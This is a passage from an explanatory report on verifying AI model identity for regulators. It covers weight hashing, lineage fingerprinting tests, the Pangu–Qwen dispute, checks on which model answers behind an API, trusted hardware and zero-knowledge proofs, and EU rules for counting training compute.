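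The name "SHA-256" alone does not fully specify how a model was hashed. Gan and Ghodsi hash models in several ways, some of which join all the layers first while others hash each layer separately. The same weights can produce a different root hash under each method. The entry should therefore state whether the hash is plain or a tree, and give the block size. It should always include all 64 characters of the hash.

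Finally, the developer should file a new hash before each version goes into use, inside or outside the company, and the registry should keep every earlier hash with its dates. Even if M's developer changed the weights every day, a year of hashes would take up less than 12 kilobytes. If cryptographers find a serious weakness in SHA-256, developers will have to hash their stored weights again with a newer algorithm while they still have those weights.

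## Recognising a model whose files have been changed

Once someone fine-tunes or quantises a model, its hash no longer matches the one on file. To link the altered copy to a registry entry, investigators can look for a model fingerprint, a measurable trait of the weights or outputs that tends to survive such changes. Even a surviving fingerprint is only approximately the same, so investigators have to decide how much similarity counts as a match.

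Suppose Model M is registered and an unfamiliar model, the suspect, appears on a download site. The investigator first assumes that someone trained the suspect independently of M. A statistical test then gives a p-value, the probability of finding at least as much similarity between the two models as was observed if that assumption is true. The investigator declares a match if the p-value falls below a threshold chosen in advance.

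### False matches in large searches

The false-positive rate of a test is the share of independent models that it wrongly matches to M. Its power, also called recall, is the share of M's real descendants that it finds. Precision is the share of declared matches that are correct, and it depends on how rare real descendants are among the models searched.

Hugging Face had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (2026), which describes a tool for checking lineage. Suppose the investigator compares M with a million of them, and 200 of these descend from M. A test with 90 per cent power and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would find 180 descendants and wrongly match 9,998 other models. Its precision would be

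180 / (180 + 9,998) ≈ 1.8 per cent.

With a false-positive rate of one in a million, the same search would produce about one false match, and precision would exceed 99 per cent. But a regulator that ran it for each of 1,000 registered models would get about 1,000 false matches in total.

Experiments alone can hardly establish a rate that low. If a method produces no false match in 100 independent trials, its true rate could still be nearly 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a false match. A mathematical guarantee is therefore much more useful in a large search than a good benchmark score.

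*modelDNA* treats a false accusation as the worst error a lineage tool can make. That is right for a lawsuit, but a regulator looking for copies of a recalled model may worry more about missing one. The regulator could pick out candidates with a lenient test that needs little compute, then confirm them with a strict one.

### Comparing two sets of weights

Investigators who have both sets of weights can use a test with such a guarantee. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes one based on the order of the hidden units in each layer. Training starts from random weights, so a unit that ends up responding to French verbs, for example, could as easily be number 17 as number 4,012. Fine-tuning changes the unit's weights but not its position. In an independently trained model, the most similar unit could be anywhere in the layer.

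The test has five steps:

1. Take the incoming weights of every hidden unit in one layer of each model.
2. Calculate how similar each of M's units is to each of the suspect's.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing of units with the highest total similarity.
4. Measure how closely the paired units' positions agree, using the rank correlation ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1)), where h is the number of units and d is the difference in position within each pair.
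5. Convert ρ to a p-value and combine the p-values from all layers.

Suppose a layer has five units, and M's units 1 to 5 pair with the suspect's units 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Of the 120 possible orders, five have a ρ of at least 0.9, so the p-value is 5/120, or about 0.04. Real layers have thousands of units, so their p-values can be far smaller.

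The guarantee holds for any training data, provided M's training treated all positions in a layer alike, as standard methods do. It requires no assumption about how the suspect model was trained.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 public models with the same 7-billion-parameter architecture, which form 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had negligible p-values. One of these pairs was Llama 2 and its descendant Llemma, which had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 was trained on. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Meta's Llama 2-70B.

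The researchers looked for false matches by training two models on the same data from different random starts. They applied four tests at each of four stages of training, and one of the 16 p-values fell below 0.05. Chance alone would produce about one such result, so a threshold of 0.05 is far too lenient for a search.

The exact test requires both models to have the same architecture and their hidden units to be in the original order. Some methods avoid the second requirement by measuring features that do not depend on order. HuRef, which Zeng and colleagues published in 2024, compares products of certain weight matrices. Each entry in these products is a sum over hidden units, so reordering the units does not change it. REEF, published in 2025, takes its fingerprint from activations, the numbers that a model's layers produce while it processes text. One can compare activations regardless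 of unit order by checking whether the same pairs of texts produce similar activations in each model. Published work has weakened some fingerprints, including HuRef's.

Zhu and colleagues also offer a more robust test. In many current models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, and anyone who moves the unit has to move both. The test pairs up the two models' units twice, once with each set of weights, and checks whether the pairings agree. It gave values near zero for every related pair, even after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. It also works on models with different architectures, and identified which layers Meta had reused from Llama 3.1-8B in the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

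This version has no mathematical guarantee. Its results on the 141 unrelated pairs were spread about as evenly as real p-values would be, but 141 pairs are too few to establish a rate of one in a million.

Neither version shows how two models are related. A match could mean that the suspect is M's child, its parent or another descendant of the same ancestor.

Distilled models are a larger gap, because Zhu and colleagues count a student as independent of its teacher if it started from its own random weights, even if it learned entirely from the teacher's answers. A negative result therefore does not rule out M as the teacher. The robust test did link DistilGPT2, a small model trained to imitate GPT-2, to GPT-2, presumably because DistilGPT2 started from some of GPT-2's weights.

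### Comparing answers

If the suspect model is available only as an online service, investigators have to work from its answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send the same short random prompts to the suspect model and its possible original, and count how often the first tokens of their answers match. They avoid prompts with an obvious continuation, since almost any model would complete "To be or not to" the same way.

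Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so the method needs a baseline. The investigator sends the same prompts to control models that are known not to be the suspect's ancestors. M counts as the parent only if the suspect agrees with M significantly more often than with every control. Suppose the suspect's token matches M's on 620 of 1,000 prompts and the closest control's on 480. A standard test for the difference between two proportions gives a z-score of about 6.3, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

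Nikolić and colleagues tested more than 600 models from Hugging Face in two benchmarks. In the main experiment, the program had to pick a model's parent from all the pre-trained models in the benchmark.

| Prompts per model | Precision, models of 1–4 billion parameters | Recall | Precision, models under 1 billion parameters | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
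| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Using more prompts finds more descendants but also produces more false matches, because the test then detects slight similarities, some of which have causes other than descent. The researchers reached similar accuracy with 500 prompts as with 3,000 random ones by choosing prompts on which the candidate models disagree most.

The choice of control models matters even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55 per cent on the larger models and below 10 per cent on the more varied small ones. A medical model may resemble any other medical model more than it resembles a set of general chatbots, so the controls for a suspect medical model should include other medical models.

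*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which the method of Nikolić and colleagues would have wrongly classified two independently trained models as related, with a p-value of about 0.00001. Both models came from the Pythia research family and had nearly the same training data. Their outputs agreed on 79.8 per cent of prompts, while one model's outputs agreed with those of its own fine-tuned descendant on only 77.1 per cent.

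That p-value is correct as a test of whether two models are more alike than the controls would suggest, but similarity doesn't prove that one model descends from the other. Frontier developers train on much of the same public text, and some may train on each other's outputs, so this kind of false match could be common among the models a registry would cover. Comparing answers is a good way to choose models for closer examination, but the evidence it gives is too weak to support an accusation.

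*Stemma* (2026) addresses the related problem of services that may run a model with unfamiliar instructions or settings. Investigators build the fingerprint from the registered model's token probabilities but need only ordinary text answers from the suspect model. Like Nikolić and colleagues, *Stemma* assumes the suspect model's provider does not adapt its service to avoid a match.

### Traces of the training order

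Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid the problem of similar training data by looking for traces of the order in which a model's data was used in training. Language models tend to retain text from late in training slightly better than earlier text. Developers usually shuffle their data, so two developers with identical data would still use different orders.

M's developer would take a sample of training passages and record when each one appeared in M's training. It would score each passage by the probability the suspect model assigns to it, and subtract an unrelated reference model's score to allow for passages that any model predicts easily. If the suspect descends from M, passages from later in M's training should score slightly higher. An independent model's scores should show no relation to the order of M's training, which gives the test an exact false-positive rate.

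The correlation is typically only 0.001 to 0.1, so the test needs many passages. The researchers used 100,000 passages of 64 tokens for descendants of Pythia models, and between one and five million for descendants of OLMo, another open family. The models had between 1 and 12 billion parameters.

A threshold of one in a million would have identified 35 of the 41 descendants tested, based on the published p-values. Three of the six missed descendants had p-values between 0.000004 and 0.00002, and testing more passages would probably have lowered these. The other three showed little or no trace of their parent, but they had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test correctly found no link between the two Pythia models whose answers had made them look related.

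Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that a test with eight million very short passages would have cost about $180 on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini in May 2025. If a service returns text without probabilities, investigators can estimate them from its answers, with some loss of accuracy.

The researchers also tried to identify a model from text alone, such as posts on a social network. One method needed several hundred thousand tokens to give consistently low p-values. Another needed far less text, but it requires the developer to repeat the last part of training several times on reshuffled data. In a simulation of this second method with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014. That may be low enough to check a single suspicion, but not to search a million accounts.

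The order test depends on a record of the order of the training data, which only the developer has. Many developers keep their training data secret, so Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of a harmless subset, such as Wikipedia articles. But a dishonest developer could query the suspect model first and then invent an order that fits its outputs. A registry could prevent this by collecting a hash of the order when training ends, before any model is suspected.

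### Family trees in public repositories

Investigators may want to trace a whole family of models rather than test one pair. On Hugging Face, uploaders can name a model's parent in an optional field, "base_model", which nobody verifies. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found the field filled in for 568,496 of 1,922,385 models, or 29.6 per cent. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, also report that fewer than 30 per cent have a declared parent. Their map of about 63,000 models, built from such declarations, leaves out most of the repository because the links are missing.

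Estimates of how many models have a descriptive page, or model card, vary more than the figures for named parents, which are the ones that matter for lineage. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found a card for 67 per cent of models, while the atlas paper reports in one place that over half lack one and in another that over 60 per cent lack one.

Researchers can recover some missing links between models from their weights. In *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) first measure the distance between the weights of each pair of models, since a fine-tuned model usually stays close to its parent. To decide which of two close models came first, they measure how many extreme values the weights contain. This number tends to rise during general pre-training and fall during fine-tuning. An algorithm then finds the family tree that best fits both measurements.

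The researchers built four collections of 105 image-recognition models, each containing five families. Their method recovered 83 to 100 per cent of the parent links in each collection, including which model was the parent. On five public versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, it made one mistake, treating two siblings as parent and child. Quantising half the models lowered the method's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

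These results may not carry over to frontier language models. The researchers told the program how many families there were and which kind of training each model had undergone, and they did not test it on language models or on a whole repository. The method also gives every model a single parent. Aiibode (2026) warns in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* that methods based on family graphs become unreliable when people merge models. *modelDNA* uses a sample of a merged model's weights to estimate how much each parent contributed, and checks these estimates against merges with published recipes.

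A lineage tool can also score well by reading what uploaders have written. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) examined a benchmark of 2,055 cases whose makers had removed the "base_model" field but left the text of the model cards. A simple program that listed model names in the order they appeared on the card put the right parent first in 54 per cent of cases, compared with 44 per cent for a more sophisticated method based on links between models. Reading the card is a sensible way to fill in a missing field, but it does not protect against false statements.

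Even careful developers make wrong declarations. Kuditipudi and colleagues found (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰) that a widely used research model, pythia-2.8b-deduped, had apparently been trained on the data set with duplicates still in it, contrary to its name and documentation. This was probably an honest labelling error, but researchers had been using the model to study how training works. The EU form's field for model dependencies also relies on what the provider declares, and an authority with access to both models' weights could check it with an independence test.

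### The Pangu dispute

In July 2025, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* claimed, based on a model fingerprint, that Huawei had derived its model Pangu Pro MoE from Qwen2.5-14B, a model by its competitor Alibaba. Huawei denied this and said it had developed and trained Pangu independently.

The evidence came from the attention layers, the parts of a model that relate the words of a text to one another. Each of these layers has four main weight matrices. The paper calculated the standard deviation of each matrix, a measure of how widely its values spread, in every layer from first to last. It then rescaled the resulting curves and compared them across models. Pangu's curves closely resembled Qwen's.

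Such a resemblance is a good reason to investigate, but the method reduces billions of weights to four numbers per layer, so two companies that chose similar architectures and training settings might get similar curves without copying. Estimating how often this happens would require many pairs of models known to be independent but built in similar ways. The paper examined 14 models, nine of them from the Qwen series, which is far too few to show that false matches are rare.

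The comparison also lacked the guarantee that Zhu and colleagues' exact test provides, but that test would not have applied because Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B have different architectures. Their robust test was designed for such cases and would have been a better choice, since both sets of weights were public. A strong match between individual hidden units would have been much harder to attribute to similar engineering.

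A negative result would have cleared Huawei only of reusing the weights that the test examined, and distillation would still have been possible. Huawei's records could have provided more direct evidence. If it trained Pangu from scratch, the weights in the earliest checkpoints should be close to random and show no trace of Qwen.

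## Checking which model answers behind a service

Pangu's weights were public, but customers of most frontier models have only an endpoint, a web address that takes requests and returns text. The EU documentation form accepts this address instead of a hash, even though the provider decides which model answers there.

### What can change behind an address

Suppose M's developer enters the address of its service on the form. The entry stays correct even if the developer changes how the service answers requests. A router may send some requests to M, some to a four-bit copy that is cheaper to run and, at busy times, some to a smaller model. The developer may also replace M with an update, or change the temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of each token is.

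*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to another with twice as many parameters. Together AI announced the switch in its public changelog. Changes can also be accidental, as in 2025, when faults in Anthropic's infrastructure affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks.

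OpenAI's older interface returns a code called a system fingerprint with each answer, to identify the configuration that served the request. Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same request 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and no code came with as much as a fifth of the answers under its name. Four of the six names were dated versions, which are supposed to stay fixed. The weights may well have stayed the same, since a change of hardware or software could also change the code. OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the code means, so customers cannot tell from a new code whether the model has changed or only the server.

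Resellers make it harder still to know which model is answering. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 unofficial resellers whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers. They examined 24 endpoints at three of these resellers, and 11 failed a fingerprint check against the advertised model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84 per cent of a set of medical exam questions correctly through the official service, but only about 37 per cent through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint matching some other model is evidence, but not proof, that the other model is answering.

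### Comparing two sets of answers

Anyone who can send requests to a service can test statistically whether it behaves like the model it advertises. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) set out the basic method in *Model Equality Testing*. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets of answers could have come from one source. Language models answer partly at random, so the auditor needs several answers to each prompt.

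The test counts how often two answers to the same prompt have the same token in the same position. Let S(A, A) be the average count for two answers from the trusted copy, S(B, B) the average for two answers from the service, and S(A, B) the average for one of each. The distance between the two sources is

D = S(A, A) + S(B, B) − 2 × S(A, B).

Suppose the answers are 50 tokens long. Two of M's answers agree in 10 positions on average, two of the service's answers in 14, and one answer from each in 9. The distance D is 10 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 6. If M were behind the service, all three averages would be about the same and D would be close to zero. The auditor can test whether 6 could be due to chance by shuffling the answers between the two groups 1,000 times and recalculating D each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance of at least 6.

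Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with about ten answers each and accepted a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The test's median power was 77.4 per cent against quantised or watermarked copies (a watermark is a slight bias in word choice that lets a provider recognise its own text). It had much less power to tell 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It always detected a swap for an entirely different model, except within the Llama family, where it detected about three in four swaps.

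In the summer of 2024, the researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, for less than a dollar per audit. Eleven of them, or 35 per cent, gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. The researchers used a stricter threshold for this test, so chance is unlikely to explain so many differences. The answers from one version of Llama 3 8B, served by Perplexity, differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did.

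Perplexity's answers were less varied than those from Meta's weights, but a different sampling setting could cause this even if Perplexity was running the same model. The test detects differences in behaviour, so the figure of 11 includes any service that ran the right weights in an unusual way.

### When the provider is cheating

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways to identify the model behind a service when the provider wants to avoid detection, and most failed. Classifiers trained to tell a model's text from that of its 8-bit copy were right about half the time, no better than chance. Models asked for their name gave at most their family and developer, and a hidden instruction often made them claim another name. Benchmarks were little better, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 per cent on a general knowledge test and its 8-bit copy scored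 77.8.

When a provider sent a fifth of requests to an 8-bit copy of the model, model equality testing flagged the service about as often as it would flag one that used only the real model. For smaller models, the test's power stayed below 20 per cent even when the copy answered every request. This is far below the median that Gao and colleagues reported, so the test's power seems to depend heavily on the model. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

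Newer tests address some of these problems. Honest providers use different temperatures, penalties for repetition and default instructions, so a test that compares a service with only one standard setup will raise false alarms. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm, describes a test that allows for this. The auditor runs the advertised model over each answer and measures how surprising the text is to it:

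z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

If M's expected surprise for an answer is 40 units, with a standard deviation of 4, and the actual surprise is 54, the answer's score is z = 3.5. The auditor first picks the temperature at which the batch's scores center on zero, which removes most of the effect of unusual settings. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3, and the service fails the check if there are more of them than almost any honest setup would produce.

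The researchers tried the test on 26 endpoints that they had classed as honest, and it flagged each of them in at most 6.9 per cent of simulated audits. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in fees. The table gives the share of such audits, using ordinary user requests, that detected a substitute for Qwen3.8-27B.

| Substitute model | 5% of answers replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
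|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, hosted by another company | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, hosted by its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |

The first two rows concern the same older model on two companies' servers, so how a substitute is run can hide it almost completely. The test is still a clear advance on model equality testing, which detected no substitution at the 10 per cent level once the researchers adjusted it to tolerate the same honest settings. *API-TAIL* also counts 8-bit weights as honest service, so a regulator who considers a compressed copy a different version would need another test.

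This test requires the advertised model's weights, so most outsiders can't use it on a closed model. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead compare a reseller with the developer's official service. They ask both to choose from a short list, such as numbers or colours, because models differ in how often they pick each option. Suppose the official service picks blue 300 times in 1,000 and the reseller picks it 5 times in 50. A standard test gives a p-value of about 0.002 for this difference. The method combines the results of five such questions so that one very unusual result counts heavily.

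Miao and colleagues could distinguish honest service from full substitution in nearly all 240 combinations of 16 current models, using 250 requests that cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models they priced. However, small changes in settings made some honest services fail the test, and a reseller could easily learn to recognise a user who asks for a random colour 50 times. The method also uses the official service as its standard, so it cannot show whether the developer itself has changed the model.

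*KBF* (2026) reports a similar check based on questions at the limits of a model's knowledge. The check caught all 155 substitutions tested and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons without a substitution. With so few comparisons, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17 per cent.

### Watching for silent updates

A registry may only need to know whether the model behind an address has changed since the last filing. Chauvin and colleagues detect this with prompts for which a model's two most likely first tokens are nearly tied. At temperature zero a model should always choose the most likely token, but when two are nearly tied, tiny rounding differences decide which one it picks. M might begin its answer to one such prompt with "the" half the time and "a" the other half. After even slight fine-tuning, it will probably give only one of them.

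Each check takes 15 short requests. The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight, including the Mistral endpoint that Together AI had redirected. They estimate that hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year. An alert does not show what changed, and new server software can also trigger one. But at that price an authority could monitor every public endpoint in its registry and ask the developer about each alert.

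### Checking the calculation itself

Auditors can learn more if the provider also returns token probabilities, which respond to small changes in the weights. Cai and colleagues found them the strongest evidence available from software alone, but in their March 2025 survey, several providers, including Anthropic and Mistral, did not return them.

Even with full access, an auditor cannot rely on repeating the calculation and looking for an exact match, because computers round numbers. In bf16, a common two-byte format, the next value after 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which the computer rounds back to 256, so adding 1 twice still gives 256. Adding the two 1s first and then adding 256 gives 258. Chips and programs add numbers in different orders, so they get slightly different results from the same weights. If the difference changes one token, the rest of the answer can change too.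 Cai and colleagues compared commercial services with their own copies of two models on 100 prompts, with random sampling turned off, and never got an exact match.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by comparing only the numbers that rounding affects least. For every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest activations in the model's last hidden layer and packs their positions and values into 258 bytes. A 2,000-token answer from M would need about 16 kilobytes. The verifier runs the same model over the finished text and accepts small differences between its activations and the provider's.

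Running a model over existing text is much faster than generating it, because the chip can process all the tokens at once. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained with the help of strangers' computers. The project used TOPLOC to check those computers' work, and the paper reports that checking is up to a hundred times faster than generation.

In experiments on three fairly small open models, Ong and colleagues detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms across different chips and software. However, a provider could evade this check by letting a cheaper model write the answer and then running M over it once to produce the right activations. The verifier therefore also has to check that M would plausibly have chosen those tokens, and *INTELLECT-2* includes a separate check on sampling.

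*DiFR* (2025) uses the random seed, the number from which a program derives all its random choices. Suppose M gives "the" a probability of 60 per cent and "a" 40 per cent, and the program picks "the" whenever its random number is below 0.6. A verifier with the seed can work out that the number was 0.35 and expects "the". Rounding changes the token only when the random number is almost exactly on the boundary, so a long run of unexpected tokens points to different weights or settings. Each token is therefore much stronger evidence than in a test that compares only overall patterns.

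Both methods require the verifier to have the weights, so they suit companies that host open models, or an authority that holds a copy of M. An ordinary customer of a closed model could not use either.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. If M runs inside one, the hardware can attest to which weights it has loaded:

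1. At startup, the hardware hashes the program that will run the model.
2. The program loads M's weights into protected memory and hashes them by the method the registry specifies.
3. The program creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one inside the protected area.
4. The hardware signs a report containing both hashes, the new public key and a random number chosen by the verifier, which stops the provider from reusing an old report. It signs with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
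5. The verifier checks the signature, compares the program's hash with that of a published program, and compares the weights' hash with the one in M's registry entry.
6. The program signs every answer with its private key, so customers can check that the answer came from the configuration in the report.

A provider that sends one request in ten to a cheaper model cannot sign those answers, so a customer who checks each signature will notice immediately, without statistical tests. The verifier never sees the weights, but the program's code must be public, because a secret program could hash M's weights and then send the request to another model.

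Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slowed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one NVIDIA H100 chip. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected version produced 943 tokens per second instead of 971, a loss of just under 3 per cent. The wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. M would need many such chips working together, which the experiment did not test.

NVIDIA builds the feature into its Hopper and Blackwell chips, so providers can already buy the hardware. But according to Ristea and Mavroudis, the key-management systems that commercial use would require do not yet exist for AI.

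Customers also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. In 2025 researchers published attacks that could defeat this kind of protection if the attacker had physical access to the server. This is a serious weakness when checking a provider, because the provider usually has physical access to the servers or rents them from a company that does. Attestation still protects well against silent updates and cheating by software alone.

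### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography could remove the need to trust hardware. In a zero-knowledge proof of inference, the provider first publishes a commitment, much like a hash, to its weights. With each answer, it sends a proof that the committed weights produced that output from that input. Anyone can check the proof without learning anything about the weights, and a false proof has a negligible chance of passing.

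The obstacle is the amount of computation these proofs need. Gao and colleagues report that in 2022 it took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image-recognition model. Ong and colleagues report that a later system, zkLLM, takes 986 seconds to prove one inference computation by the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the largest model for which they give a figure. They estimate that a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days with a separate proof for each token, though a single proof covering the finished text could be much quicker. But M has about 30 times as many parameters as this Llama 2 model, so if proving time grew in proportion, even one computation would take over eight hours to prove.

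Most of these systems also require the provider to rewrite the model in a restricted form of arithmetic, which lowers its quality and rules out the fastest software. The proof would then apply to a converted copy of M. A regulator might use such proofs to spot-check a few answers, but they are far too slow for a commercial service.

### Linking a safety test to the model on sale

The laboratory that tested "M preview" could use some of these methods to check whether customers are getting the same model. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety tests inside trusted hardware, which protects the developer's weights and the auditor's sensitive test data. The signed report could contain the results and hashes of the weights and the test. If M's public service later presented an attestation with the same weights hash, anyone could confirm that the laboratory had tested the weights the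 service now uses. If the hashes differed, the regulator would know that the results applied to another version. The report would also need hashes of the filters, system instructions and settings, because services with identical weights, such as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, can behave differently.

Without special hardware, the laboratory can save a few hundred of M preview's answers to ordinary prompts on the day of the test. After the launch, it can send the same prompts to the public service and run an equality test on the two sets of answers. This costs little and would catch many updates that an honest developer forgets to mention. It would probably not catch a developer who recognised the prompts, and a new system instruction could make unchanged weights fail the test.

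None of this helps with the "internal model" in the incident report, because it has no public address where the laboratory could send prompts. The regulator would need the developer to run attestation on its internal servers as well, or to let an inspector prompt the model there.

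## Counting the compute of a training run

A developer knows roughly how much computing power it used to train a model, even if the model has no public address. Training compute is the main figure in the notification that a provider sends the European Commission about a model with systemic risk, and California uses it to decide which models its law covers. The developer can calculate this figure from the hardware or from the model's design.

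### Two formulas

The guidelines of the European Commission accept either method. The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they ran, and H is the peak number of operations one chip can perform per second. U is the average share of that peak that the chips achieved, which is below 1 because they spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other.

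Suppose M's developer used 12,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips for 88 days, or 7.6 × 10⁶ seconds. The Commission puts the peak of an H100 at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. If the chips averaged 40 per cent of that, M's main run took

12,000 × (7.6 × 10⁶) × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

If the number of chips changed during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period separately and adds up the results.

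The architecture method counts the operations that the model's design requires. For large dense language models it comes down to the rule of thumb

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A token counts again each time the model trains on it. One model in the Commission's examples trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times over, so its D is about 10 trillion.

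The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training needs per parameter per token. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token, using each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, the software works out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about four more operations per parameter. Generating text requires only the forward pass, so it needs 2 operations per parameter per token.

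For M, both formulas give 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but only because the invented numbers fit. Real figures often disagree.

### Where the formulas go wrong

U is the weak point of the hardware formula. If M's developer had assumed 50 per cent instead of measuring 40, the result would have been 4.5 × 10²⁵.

One of the Commission's own examples seems to have this problem. The documentation for a language model with one billion parameters reports 370,000 hours of H100 use, which the Commission converts to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP by assuming 50 per cent utilisation. By the architecture formula, a model of that size would need about 110 trillion training tokens to use that much compute. The language models for which the Commission gives a token count were trained on 3 to 36 trillion tokens. The chips were probably much less busy than assumed, or were partly doing work that does not belong in the total.

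Some of that other work is recomputation. The backward pass needs the activations from the forward pass, but storing them all takes a lot of memory, so engineers often discard some and calculate them again. Recalculating all of them adds another forward pass, which raises the total from 6 operations per parameter per token to 8. The Commission lets providers leave recomputation out of the count. A developer whose monitoring software includes it could measure 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for M's main run, a third more than the count without it.

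An H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, so a developer must use the values of H and U for the number format it used.

The architecture formula, 6PD, overstates the training compute of mixture-of-experts models if P counts all their parameters, because these models use only some of their weights for each token. For a model with 1 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them per token and trains on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 9.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP if P includes every parameter. That is nine times the EU threshold for systemic risk. If P includes only the active parameters, the result is 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than half the threshold and roughly right. The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters and offers the formula only for dense models.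 A provider that applied it to this model anyway would overstate its compute by a factor of about 20.

Long texts cause a smaller error, because 6PD ignores the work a language model does to compare each token with earlier ones. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020), which the guidelines cite, treats this work as negligible if the width of the model's layers is well above a twelfth of the text's length in tokens. If M's layers were 16,000 numbers wide, this work would add about 4 per cent to the compute when training on texts of 8,000 tokens, but about two-thirds on texts of 128,000 tokens. The guidelines appear to have copied the condition wrongly, since they compare a twelfth of the text's length with the number of parameters instead of the width of the layers. Every large language model easily meets that condition, which requires only well over 83,000 parameters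 even for a text of a million tokens.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that score well. Suppose it makes ten attempts of equal length for each one it learns from. Generating them takes 10 × 2P operations for every token it learns from, and the learning takes another 6P. The total is 26P, more than four times what the formula gives if D includes only the tokens used for learning. This kind of training used to be a small part of total training compute. Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of its compute for the R1 model on post-training, the stage after pre-training, to improve the model's reasoning.

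### What the Commission counts

Measuring every chip perfectly would not settle which computing work counts toward the model. A recital of the AI Act mentions pre-training, synthetic data generation (using a model to produce training material) and fine-tuning. The European Commission's guidelines turn this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. An annex applies the rule to particular kinds of work.

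| Computing work | Does it count? | Commission's reason or detail |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters | Yes | It contributes directly to the model |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Yes, including discarded samples | The provider needed all the samples to select the good ones |
| Training other weights that the provider merges into the model or starts from | Yes | None given |
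| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | It may be impossible to tell from other public data |
| Evaluations and attempts to make the model misbehave | No | They only diagnose the model |
| Exploratory research and failed synthetic-data experiments | No | They help only through what people learn from them |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No | None given |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning | No | None given |
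| Recomputing activations to save memory | No | None given |

For M, an earlier model of the same size generated 10 trillion tokens of private text, and the developer kept the best trillion for training. The discarded nine trillion still count, so generating the text adds

2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Post-training used another 0.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, bringing M's cumulative total to 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP (3.6 + 0.8 + 0.6). Compute outside the main run makes up more than a quarter of the total.

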